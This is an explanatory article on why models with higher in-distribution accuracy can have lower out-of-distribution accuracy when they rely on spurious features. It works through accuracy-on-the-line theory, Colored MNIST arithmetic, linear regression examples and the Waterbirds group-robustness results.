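# When higher in-distribution accuracy means lower out-of-distribution accuracy: inverse correlation under spurious features

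## Accuracy before and after a shift, and why the two usually rise together

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to label new ones. If most training photographs of cows show pasture, the classifier can learn to use grass, as well as the animal's shape, as evidence for the label "cow". This helps on new photographs of the same kind but fails when the background is different. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives an example in which a commercial labelling service assigned "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture, but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two photographs of cows on a beach.

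A distribution shift is a change in the data between training and use. Most models lose accuracy under one, but their ranking usually stays the same, so the models that were more accurate before the shift are also more accurate after it. Under some shifts the ranking reverses, and models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on the new data. This reversal is called an inverse correlation, and its usual cause is a spurious feature like the grass.

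### Terms

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution, with the same task and labels. Beery and colleagues measured both with images from camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild and triggered by heat or motion. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19% on other images from those locations and 41% on images from nine new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the scenery accounts for some of the errors, but a large gap remains even with most of the scenery removed.

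A core feature, such as the shape of a cow, keeps the same relation to the label across the distributions under consideration. A spurious feature, such as the grass behind the cow, predicts the label in training but predicts it less well, or in the opposite direction, after the shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into two parts, $x = (x^c, x^s)$. Given the label $y$, the core part $x^c$ has the same distribution in training and test data, and the spurious part $x^s$ does not. The link between cows and grass is real in the training photographs, so a model that uses it gains accuracy on similar photographs.

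Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model to minimize its average loss on the training data. This can lead the model to use any feature that lowers the average loss, whether the feature is core or spurious.

### One point per model

Researchers study this subject by training many models on the same distribution, measuring the ID and OOD accuracy of each, and drawing a scatter plot with one point per model, with ID accuracy on the x-axis and OOD accuracy on the y-axis. The set of models plotted is the model population. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy depends on both the population and the shift, so choosing different models can change it.

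Most such plots scale both axes with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It maps an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a rising straight line through raw accuracies eventually reaches the edge of the plot. The transform removes this edge by spreading out the values near it, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. Because the transform preserves order, it cannot turn a falling pattern into a rising one.

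On these axes the usual finding has a simple form:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

When the slope $a$ is positive, this is called accuracy on the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two patterns by the sign of the slope and call the negative case "accuracy-on-the-inverse-line".

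### Accuracy on the line

The pattern first appeared in work on rebuilt test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, closely followed the original procedure to assemble new test images for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but their accuracy on the new test set was nearly a linear function of their accuracy on the old one. To illustrate how this could happen, the researchers imagined both test sets as mixtures of the same easy and hard images in different proportions.

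In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) then tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including evaluations of checkpoints (a model's weights saved at one point in training). The models included many convolutional networks, as well as nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, kernel machines and logistic regression. The table gives their main results, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD scores, on probit axes, that the fitted line accounts for.

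| Training data | OOD test data | What changes | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Second rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Source of the images | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Source of the images | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | Artificial brightening | 0.940 | 519 |
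| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | YCB-Objects OOD | Background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Later images | Years and region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (camera traps) | New cameras | Location | 0.881 pretrained, 0.536 from scratch | 66 and 63 |

Older theory bounds the gap between the two accuracies by a distance between the distributions, so models could fall in any order within a band. Miller and colleagues instead found that models fall close to a line, though generally not the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal. A standard network's accuracy, for example, is 8 to 9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. Changing the hyperparameters, the size of the training set or the length of training moved models along the same line. In one experiment they evaluated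 networks after each of 350 passes through the training data, and a line still fitted the points with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

They also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17-WILDS, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue from a hospital not included in the training data, models with 95% ID accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% OOD. When Gaussian noise was added to the CIFAR-10 test images, the $R^2$ between ID and OOD accuracy was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. An earlier version of the camera-trap benchmark put photographs from the same burst into both the training set and the ID test set. Fine-tuned models then had similarly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores.

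Pretraining, in which a model first learns from another dataset, had mixed effects. Fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images but followed a separate line on the camera traps. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 with no further training lay above the common line. Miller and colleagues described these exceptions as weak correlations or separate trends, and none was a clear downward-sloping line.

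### Two explanations of the line

Miller and colleagues offered a small mathematical model in which the line can be derived. There are two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and the input is a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift replaces $\mu$ by $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma\sigma$, where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive and $\Delta$ is a random direction. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

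$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes and every classifier lies close to a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The argument depends on $\Delta$ being unrelated to the classifiers. If the shift acts against a feature that some classifiers weigh heavily and others ignore, the last term varies between models and is large and negative for those that weigh the feature heavily.

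In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) dropped the Gaussian assumption and gave two conditions that together are enough to produce an approximately linear trend.

The first is that examples have similar probabilities before and after the shift. Mania and Sra do not require this of every conceivable set of examples, only of the sets that three models at a time pick out by which of them are right and which are wrong. If $P(A)$ is the probability of such a set before the shift and $Q(A)$ its probability afterwards, they require

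$$(1-\delta_1)P(A) - \nu_1 \;\le\; Q(A) \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)P(A) + \nu_2$$

for small constants. They checked this on 66 ImageNet models, which give 274,560 such sets. For all of them, $Q(A)$ was at most 38% above $P(A)$ plus a further 0.8 percentage points, and at most 31% below it minus a further 0.5 points. For 95% of them a much narrower range was enough.

The other condition is that a more accurate model rarely fails where a less accurate one succeeds. Mania and Sra call the probability of such a failure the dominance probability, and they cap it at 0.05 in most of their ImageNet calculations. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) supported this assumption in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, where they found that contemporary image classifiers make highly similar predictions. Both papers left open why the predictions are so similar.

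Suppose one model is more accurate than another before the shift. Let $G$ be the examples that only the stronger model gets right and $L$ the examples that only the weaker one gets right. The stronger model's lead is $P(G) - P(L)$ before the shift and $Q(G) - Q(L)$ after it. The dominance condition makes $P(L)$ small. Because the probabilities of these sets are similar before and after the shift, $Q(L)$ is also small and $Q(G)$ is close to $P(G)$, so the stronger model keeps most of its lead. Mania and Sra extended this reasoning to three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. With the ImageNet constants and dominance probabilities of at most 0.05, some straight line relating accuracy before and after the shift passes within 4.2 percentage points of all three models.

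### What a reversed feature breaks

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* uses the example of cows that usually appear on grass and camels that usually appear on sand. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs before the shift and 5% after it. One model classifies only by shape and is right 80% of the time whatever the background. Another classifies only by background.

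| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the shape model | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the background model | 95% | 5% |
| Only the background model is right ($G$) | 19% | 1% |
| Only the shape model is right ($L$) | 4% | 76% |

The background model leads by 15 points before the shift and trails by 75 after it, because the condition of similar probabilities has failed. Under the constants that Mania and Sra fitted to ImageNet, the probability of a set of examples could rise from 4% to about 6%, but here it rises to 76%. The dominance condition still holds on the original data, since the more accurate model fails where the other succeeds in only 4% of cases. On ID data alone, the two models therefore behave as the theory of the line requires.

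Real models rely on a mix of cues, and the effect is milder. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ERM with invariant risk minimization, a training method meant to discourage reliance on features whose relation to the label varies between training environments. The task was text classification with a cue about actors planted in the data. ERM scored higher than invariant risk minimization when the cue agreed with the label (0.870 to 0.726) and lower when the cue contradicted it (0.574 to 0.671).

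Miller and colleagues pointed out that where the line holds, picking the model that does best on the ID test set also finds the best one for shifted data. Choosing a model by its held-out ID accuracy is called ID validation. In the example of the cows and camels, where the relationship reverses, ID validation selects the model whose accuracy falls to 5% after the shift.

Studies differ on how often the order reverses on real data. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues saw no such trade-off in a large survey, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, but Teney, Lin and colleagues found it on several commonly used datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The selection of models, the pooling of test examples or something else may hide a reversal. If ID accuracy can rank models in the wrong order, developers need to know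 when they can still choose by it and what to use when they cannot.

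## Coloured digits: how one misleading feature reverses the ranking of models

The two models in the cow and camel example were hypothetical. To study the same reversal in trained networks, researchers often use Colored MNIST, a small artificial dataset in which colour takes the place of the background. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), along with the training method of that name. They chose how reliably shape and colour each predict the label, so simple arithmetic gives the accuracy of a model that relies on shape, colour or a mix of the two.

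### How the dataset works

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a task with two classes in three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 receive the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 receive the label 1.
2. Each label flips with a probability of 25%.
3. Each image takes the colour that matches its label (red for 1, green for 0), except that the colour flips with a set probability.

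The probability in step 3 depends on the domain, a group of data that shares the same conditions. It is 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain. Colour therefore agrees with the label in 80% of images in the first training domain, 90% in the second and only 10% in the test domain.

Because the labels are flipped before the digits are coloured, colour follows the final label even where that label is wrong, while shape follows only the original label. A model that reads every digit correctly is therefore right 75% of the time in all three domains, which makes shape the core feature. Colour is the spurious feature, but it predicts the label better than shape does in training. Later papers on training for unfamiliar data, including *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) and *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*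 (2025), construct the dataset the same way.

### The price of relying on colour

If the two training domains are the same size, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images. Whether shape matches the label is independent of whether colour does, so the share of images in which both match is the product of their probabilities.

| | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 63.75% | 7.5% |
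| Only shape matches | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Only colour matches | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% | 22.5% |

Suppose a model follows colour on a randomly chosen fraction $w$ of images and shape on the rest. Its accuracies, in percent, are

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = 75 + 10w, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = 75 - 65w.$$

At $w = 0$ the model scores 75% both ID and OOD. At $w = 0.5$ it scores 80% ID and 42.5% OOD, and at $w = 1$ it scores 85% ID and 10% OOD. For each percentage point of ID accuracy the model gains by using colour, it loses 6.5 points of OOD accuracy. If we plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for models that differ only in $w$, the points fall on a straight line that slopes steeply downwards.

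The model at the bottom of that line is also the best possible ID predictor. Shape and colour indicate different labels on 32.5% of the ID images, and colour is right on about 65% of those. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. Following colour is therefore the best rule in both cases. No model can beat 85% on new ID images, because the remaining errors come from random flips.

Colour also predicts the label better than shape within each training domain. Even in the domain where colour agrees with the label only 80% of the time, colour is right and shape is wrong on 20% of the images, while the reverse is true on 15%. The only sign that colour is the misleading feature is that how often it agrees with the label differs between the two domains, while for shape this stays the same.

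Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the dataset to two binary inputs, shape and colour, and calculated what ERM learns from them. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and a squared-error loss, the ERM predictor outputs about 0.89 when both inputs are $+1$, and about $-0.31$ when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$. The output is smaller in magnitude when the inputs differ, but its sign always follows colour. In the test domain this predictor is wrong 90% of the time and has a loss of 0.985, compared with 0.375 for a predictor that uses only shape and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

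### What trained networks did

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the coloured images with ERM and with invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM discourages using colour here because colour predicts the label more reliably in one training domain than in the other, so no classifier that uses it is optimal in both. They also trained an ERM network on greyscale versions of the images. The table gives their averages over ten runs, with two calculated rows for reference.

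| Model | Accuracy in the training domains | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Shape alone, read perfectly (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network's 87.4% is above the 85% ceiling, which a network can exceed only on its own training images, by memorizing some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is a better guide to how much it relies on colour. Solving $75 - 65w = 17.1$ gives a $w$ of about 0.89, or an accuracy of about 84% on new images from the training domains.

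The ERM network is 13.9 points more accurate than the greyscale network in the training domains but 55.9 points less accurate in the test domain. However, the greyscale network is more accurate than the IRM network in both the training and test domains, so the order does not reverse for every pair.

Three training methods are too few to establish a correlation. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports a negative correlation between validation accuracy and OOD accuracy across a set of models trained on Colored MNIST. Selecting models by ID validation accuracy on this dataset therefore tends to favour those that do worse after the shift.

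### The feature does not have to reverse

A colour that switches from 85% agreement to 10% is an extreme case. To see how much change is necessary, let $c$ be the accuracy of shape, $p$ the accuracy of colour before the shift and $q$ its accuracy afterwards. A model that follows colour on a fraction $w$ of images then scores

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = c + w(p - c), \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = c + w(q - c).$$

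More reliance on colour raises ID accuracy if $p > c$ and lowers OOD accuracy if $q < c$. The ranking therefore reverses whenever colour predicts the label better than shape does before the shift and worse after it, even if colour is still right more often than not. If colour agreed with the label in 60% of the test images, for example, OOD accuracy would be $75 - 15w$, which still falls as $w$ rises.

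When shape is the better predictor in training, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy no longer conflict. Kamath and colleagues worked through a variant in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. ERM and IRM then both follow shape and are 90% accurate everywhere. ERM still has the lower loss in training (0.15 and 0.16, against 0.18 for IRM) and the higher loss after colour reverses (0.28, against 0.18).

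Linear regression gives a similar result even when the spurious correlation does not reverse. Let $y = x + e$, where the error $e$ has variance $s^2$, and let the spurious feature be $z = y + n$, where the noise $n$ has variance $a^2$ ID and $b^2$ OOD. The shift changes only the variance of $n$. Here $x$ helps to produce $y$, and $y$ helps to produce $z$. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) mentions a medical setting with this structure, where a model predicts a condition from its causes and symptoms and the patients differ between hospitals.

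A model that uses only $x$ predicts $\hat{y} = x$ and has a mean squared error of $s^2$ in both places. A model that uses both features predicts $\hat{y} = (1-k)x + kz$, where $k$ is the weight on the spurious feature. Its prediction error is $(1-k)e - kn$, so its mean squared error is

$$(1-k)^2 s^2 + k^2 \cdot \text{Var}(n).$$

The value of $k$ that minimizes the ID error is $s^2/(s^2 + a^2)$. With this weight, adding $z$ lowers the ID error from $s^2$ to

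$$\frac{s^2 a^2}{s^2 + a^2}.$$

The OOD error becomes

$$\frac{a^4 s^2 + s^4 b^2}{(s^2 + a^2)^2},$$

which is greater than $s^2$ exactly when $b^2 > s^2 + 2a^2$. Below that threshold the spurious feature becomes noisier without doing net harm.

Take $s^2 = 1$, $a^2 = 0.25$ and $b^2 = 4$. The shift is large enough because $b^2$ exceeds the threshold of 1.5. The best ID weight is 0.8. Adding $z$ with this weight lowers the ID error from 1 to 0.2 but raises the OOD error from 1 to 2.6. Other weights give the following errors.

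| Weight $k$ on the spurious feature | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

From 0 to 0.2, a higher weight lowers both ID and OOD error, because even a noisy $z$ carries some information about $y$. From 0.2 to 0.8, ID error continues to fall while OOD error rises. Above 0.8, both rise. Under the same shift, the correlation would therefore be positive for models with weights below 0.2 or above 0.8 and negative for models in between.

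### A theorem for linear models

Teney and colleagues proved a more general result for linear regression with any number of core and spurious features. Each spurious feature, like $z$, is the target plus noise whose scale differs between ID and OOD data. If that scale changes enough, adding another spurious feature to the model lowers its ID error and raises its OOD error. They deliberately restricted the proof to linear models because a trade-off in more flexible models would be less surprising.

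The printed formulas contain two errors. They subtract the losses in opposite orders on the two sides of the equation, so the signs do not match. They also calculate the OOD errors with coefficients refitted to the OOD data. Refitting would remove the effect, because adding a feature cannot increase a least-squares model's error on the distribution it is fitted to. In the numerical example, refitting on OOD data gives a weight of 0.2 and an error of 0.8, below the error of 1 from $x$ alone.

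The proof begins with the right quantity, the OOD error of a model with coefficients from ID data. It splits this error into the error of the best OOD coefficients and the extra error from using the ID coefficients instead. For the model that uses both features, these parts are 0.8 and 1.8, which add up to 2.6. For the model that uses only $x$, they are 1 and 0, because its best coefficient is the same on ID and OOD data. Adding $z$ lowers the error by 0.2 because $z$ carries information, but raises it by 1.8 because the ID weight on $z$ is too high for the noisier OOD data.

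The theorem's condition refers to the absolute size of the change in noise variance, but with one core and one spurious feature, only an increase greater than $s^2 + a^2$ does harm. Teney and colleagues call the underlying problem misspecification, meaning that the best model by the training objective is not the best model OOD.

The effect can also occur when the spurious feature's own noise stays constant. Arjovsky and colleagues used a regression with the same structure, but kept the variance of $n$ at 1 and changed the variance of $e$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. Least squares on equal amounts of data from both gives $z$ a weight of about 0.94. In a new domain where the variance of $e$ is 0.1, predicting from $x$ alone gives an error of 0.1, while the pooled model has an error of about 0.88. The spurious feature is as accurate as before, but the core feature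 is now much more accurate and the model still gives it little weight.

### Why training uses a spurious feature it does not need

In Colored MNIST and in the regression, the core feature leaves errors that the spurious feature can reduce, so using both lowers a model's average loss. In real tasks, the core feature is often enough by itself. An animal's shape, for example, is usually enough to identify it, yet classifiers still use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for the cause in deliberately easy tasks. In these tasks, the core feature perfectly determines the label, and its distribution never changes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core feature given the label.

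They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew. Both concern the majority of training examples, on which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minority on which it disagrees.

Geometric skew arises because a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples. Nagarajan and colleagues studied the max-margin classifier, which is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. They found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the overall size of these weights grows with the number of examples, and they suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs weights large enough to separate all the examples with it. If the classifier also uses the spurious feature, it can separate most of the majority with that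 feature and needs the core feature mainly for the much smaller minority. This takes smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature even though the core feature alone could separate every example.

Their theorem puts bounds on the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ of a spurious feature with values $\pm 1$. Let $r$ be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. Then

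$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

As the spurious correlation in training gets stronger, the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound on the weight approaches 1. At a weight of 1, the score falls by 2 when the feature changes sign, so an example with a score of 1 drops to $-1$ and the classifier gets it wrong. With no spurious correlation, the two groups are equally large, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper bound approaches 0. In a version of MNIST with an added two-valued feature, the max-margin classifier's OOD accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation got stronger.

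Statistical skew comes from the way gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights in small steps. At the start, every example has about the same influence on each step. If the spurious feature has values $\pm B$ and agrees with the label with probability $p$, the early steps increase its weight in proportion to $(2p - 1)B$, which is zero when $p = 0.5$ and $0.8B$ when $p = 0.9$. Later steps can correct the weight, but they become smaller as the model fits the examples better. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in data without geometric skew, the contribution of the spurious feature relative to the core feature shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and more slowly for higher $p$. At this rate, halving the contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand units to a million.

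One of their experiments isolates statistical skew. For the control, they made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. For the skewed set, they duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the disagreeing one by 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points for a classifier to separate, so the geometry stays the same and only the proportions change. They trained fully connected networks on digits with the spurious feature in an extra image channel, and ResNets (a type of deep image network) on CIFAR-10 images with a coloured line. In both tasks, networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced set.

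The two skews explain why a model relies on a spurious feature, but they do not guarantee an inverse correlation. If the core feature determines the label, a model that identifies that feature perfectly is 100% accurate before and after the shift, and no other model can have higher ID accuracy. An inverse correlation requires the spurious feature to improve accuracy on held-out ID data. That can happen when models still misidentify some shapes, as in the cow and camel example, where $p > c$ and the same arithmetic applies as for the coloured digits.

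### What the digits leave out

The 25% of flipped labels create much of the conflict in Colored MNIST. Without them, a model that reads digits well would approach 100% accuracy, well above the 85% that colour offers, and the best ID predictor would use shape. The dataset demonstrates that the ranking can reverse, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens in data that wasn't designed to cause it. Memorizing the flipped labels can also affect a network, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines this effect with a noisier variant of the dataset.

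Colour is also an unusually clear-cut spurious feature, since it has two values and everyone knows it is there. Nagarajan and colleagues described a less obvious case with photographs of cats and dogs. They tinted most of the training images blue and the rest green, regardless of label, and tinted all the test images green. A ResNet's accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. A person looking at the images would not notice this correlation.

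Colour is 80% reliable in one training domain and 90% reliable in the other, and this difference is a clue that many datasets lack. Ye and colleagues considered a version in which colour matches the label perfectly in every training domain and reverses everywhere else. The training data are then equally consistent with telling digits apart and telling colours apart, so no training method can determine from the data alone which task the designers intended.

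The formula $75 - 65w$ assumes that every model reads digits equally well. Real models differ in this too, and better reading raises accuracy both before and after the shift. A model that reads shape with 60% accuracy and follows colour on a fifth of images scores 65% ID and 50% OOD. Improving its reading of shape to the maximum of 75% raises its accuracy to 77% ID and 62% OOD. If it then follows colour on half of the images, it reaches 80% ID but drops to 42.5% OOD. OOD accuracy therefore rises with ID accuracy across models that differ mostly in how well they read shape, but falls across models that differ mostly in how much they rely on colour.

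## Bird photographs and dated research abstracts: accuracy traced across training epochs

Colored MNIST shows that the ranking of models can reverse when a designer sets the reliability of shape and colour by hand. Teney and colleagues looked for the same reversal in bird photographs and dated research papers by measuring ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). They found a trade-off between the two on both datasets. In the bird photographs, the background is a planted spurious feature. Part of the trade-off in the research papers, which have no planted feature, may come from changes in how common each subject is.

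### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the bird dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs in one existing collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

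In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other group sizes in the table are estimates from these figures.

| Group | Does the background match? | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Yes | about 3,500 | 73% |
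| Waterbird on water | Yes | about 1,060 | 22% |
| Landbird on water | No | about 180 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | No | 56 | 1% |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 95% of such images but wrong on every image in the two mismatched groups. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. Waterbirds is still a common test for new methods. For example, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) used it alongside Colored MNIST in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*.

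Unlike the coloured digits, these images have no randomly flipped labels, so any trade-off is between models that still misidentify some birds.

### The test backgrounds are balanced, not reversed

In the dataset paper, Sagawa and colleagues put half of the test landbirds and half of the test waterbirds on land backgrounds, and the rest on water backgrounds. The background in the test set therefore gives no information about the label. Teney and colleagues describe the correlation between birds and backgrounds as reversed in the test set, but in that case the background would usually indicate the wrong label. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images, and notes only that the imbalance in the test set differs from that in training.

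Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set to measure accuracy on the rare groups precisely. With the training set's proportions, the test set would contain only about 70 images of waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on that few images has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

An example shows how much the difference between balanced and reversed backgrounds matters. Suppose model A is right on 99% of images with a matching background and 60% of images with a mismatched one. Model B, which relies less on the background, scores 94% and 88%.

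| Images with a matching background | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| 50%, balanced | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| 5%, reversed | 62.0% | 88.3% |

Model A is ahead of model B only if more than about 85% of the backgrounds match. Balancing the backgrounds is therefore enough to put model B ahead, and reversing the correlation widens its lead.

Worst-group accuracy is calculated within each group, so the proportions affect it only through sampling error. If each model does equally well in both mismatched groups, worst-group accuracy is 60% for model A and 88% for model B under all three conditions. The mistaken description does not undermine the worst-group results of Teney and colleagues, but it does affect what "OOD" means here. Sagawa and colleagues define the worst case over every mixture of the four groups, and that worst case is a test set containing only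 the hardest group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a harsher measure than average accuracy on the balanced test set.

The same test images can also provide an estimate of ID accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the accuracy in each group by the group's share of the training set:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} \approx 0.73\,a_{\text{land, land}} + 0.22\,a_{\text{water, water}} + 0.04\,a_{\text{land, water}} + 0.01\,a_{\text{water, land}},$$

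where the first subscript is the type of bird and the second is the background. If a model's accuracy on waterbirds on land rises by 30 points, its ID accuracy rises by only about a third of a point. A loss of half a point on landbirds on land is enough to cancel that gain.

### Longer training can help one method and hurt another

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, upweighting, and group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) for training a pretrained ResNet-50. Upweighting draws training images from the four groups with equal probability. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Upweighting and group DRO both require a group label for every training image.

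| Method | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Ranking the methods by worst-group accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by ID accuracy. Going from ERM to group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by about 8 points for each point of ID accuracy lost. Group DRO's ID accuracy is below the 95% achieved by the rule that looks only at the background. Sagawa and colleagues chose the epoch for every method by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so ID validation does not explain the ERM model's low worst-group score.

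The reversal did not occur on the MultiNLI dataset, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Upweighting scored below ERM there on both average accuracy (81.2% versus 82.8%) and worst-group accuracy (64.8% versus 66.4%).

They also varied how closely the Waterbirds models could fit the training data by stopping after one epoch, applying a strong penalty on large weights, or training for 300 epochs with standard settings.

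| Training | ERM, ID | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, ID | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| 300 epochs | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy both rise for ERM, while for group DRO ID accuracy rises and worst-group accuracy falls. The correlation is therefore positive for ERM and negative for group DRO, even though both use the same images and the same type of network.

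After one epoch, the ERM model scores much like the rule that uses only the background. To fit the remaining training images, it has to learn something about the birds, which helps in every group. Group DRO puts weight on the rare groups from the start and already does well on them after one epoch. By epoch 300, both models classify every training image correctly and the training loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost no basis for weighting some groups over others. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the low worst-group accuracy at this stage to poor generalization from the rare groups, since the models classify the rare training images correctly but often misclassify new ones. Part of the decline under group DRO may therefore come from memorizing a few dozen images rather than from greater reliance on the background.

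### Plotting every epoch

Sagawa and colleagues reported a few selected models, while Teney and colleagues plotted whole training runs. For Waterbirds they used three kinds of training:

- ERM
- resampling, which makes the four groups equally common in training
- selective mixup

Mixup trains a model on weighted averages of two examples and their labels. Selective mixup restricts which examples can form a pair, for instance to birds of the same type on different backgrounds, or birds of different types on the same background.

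They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and plotted ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy with one point per epoch. For each run they highlighted the epochs with the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy, since a developer selecting by either measure would keep the corresponding checkpoint.
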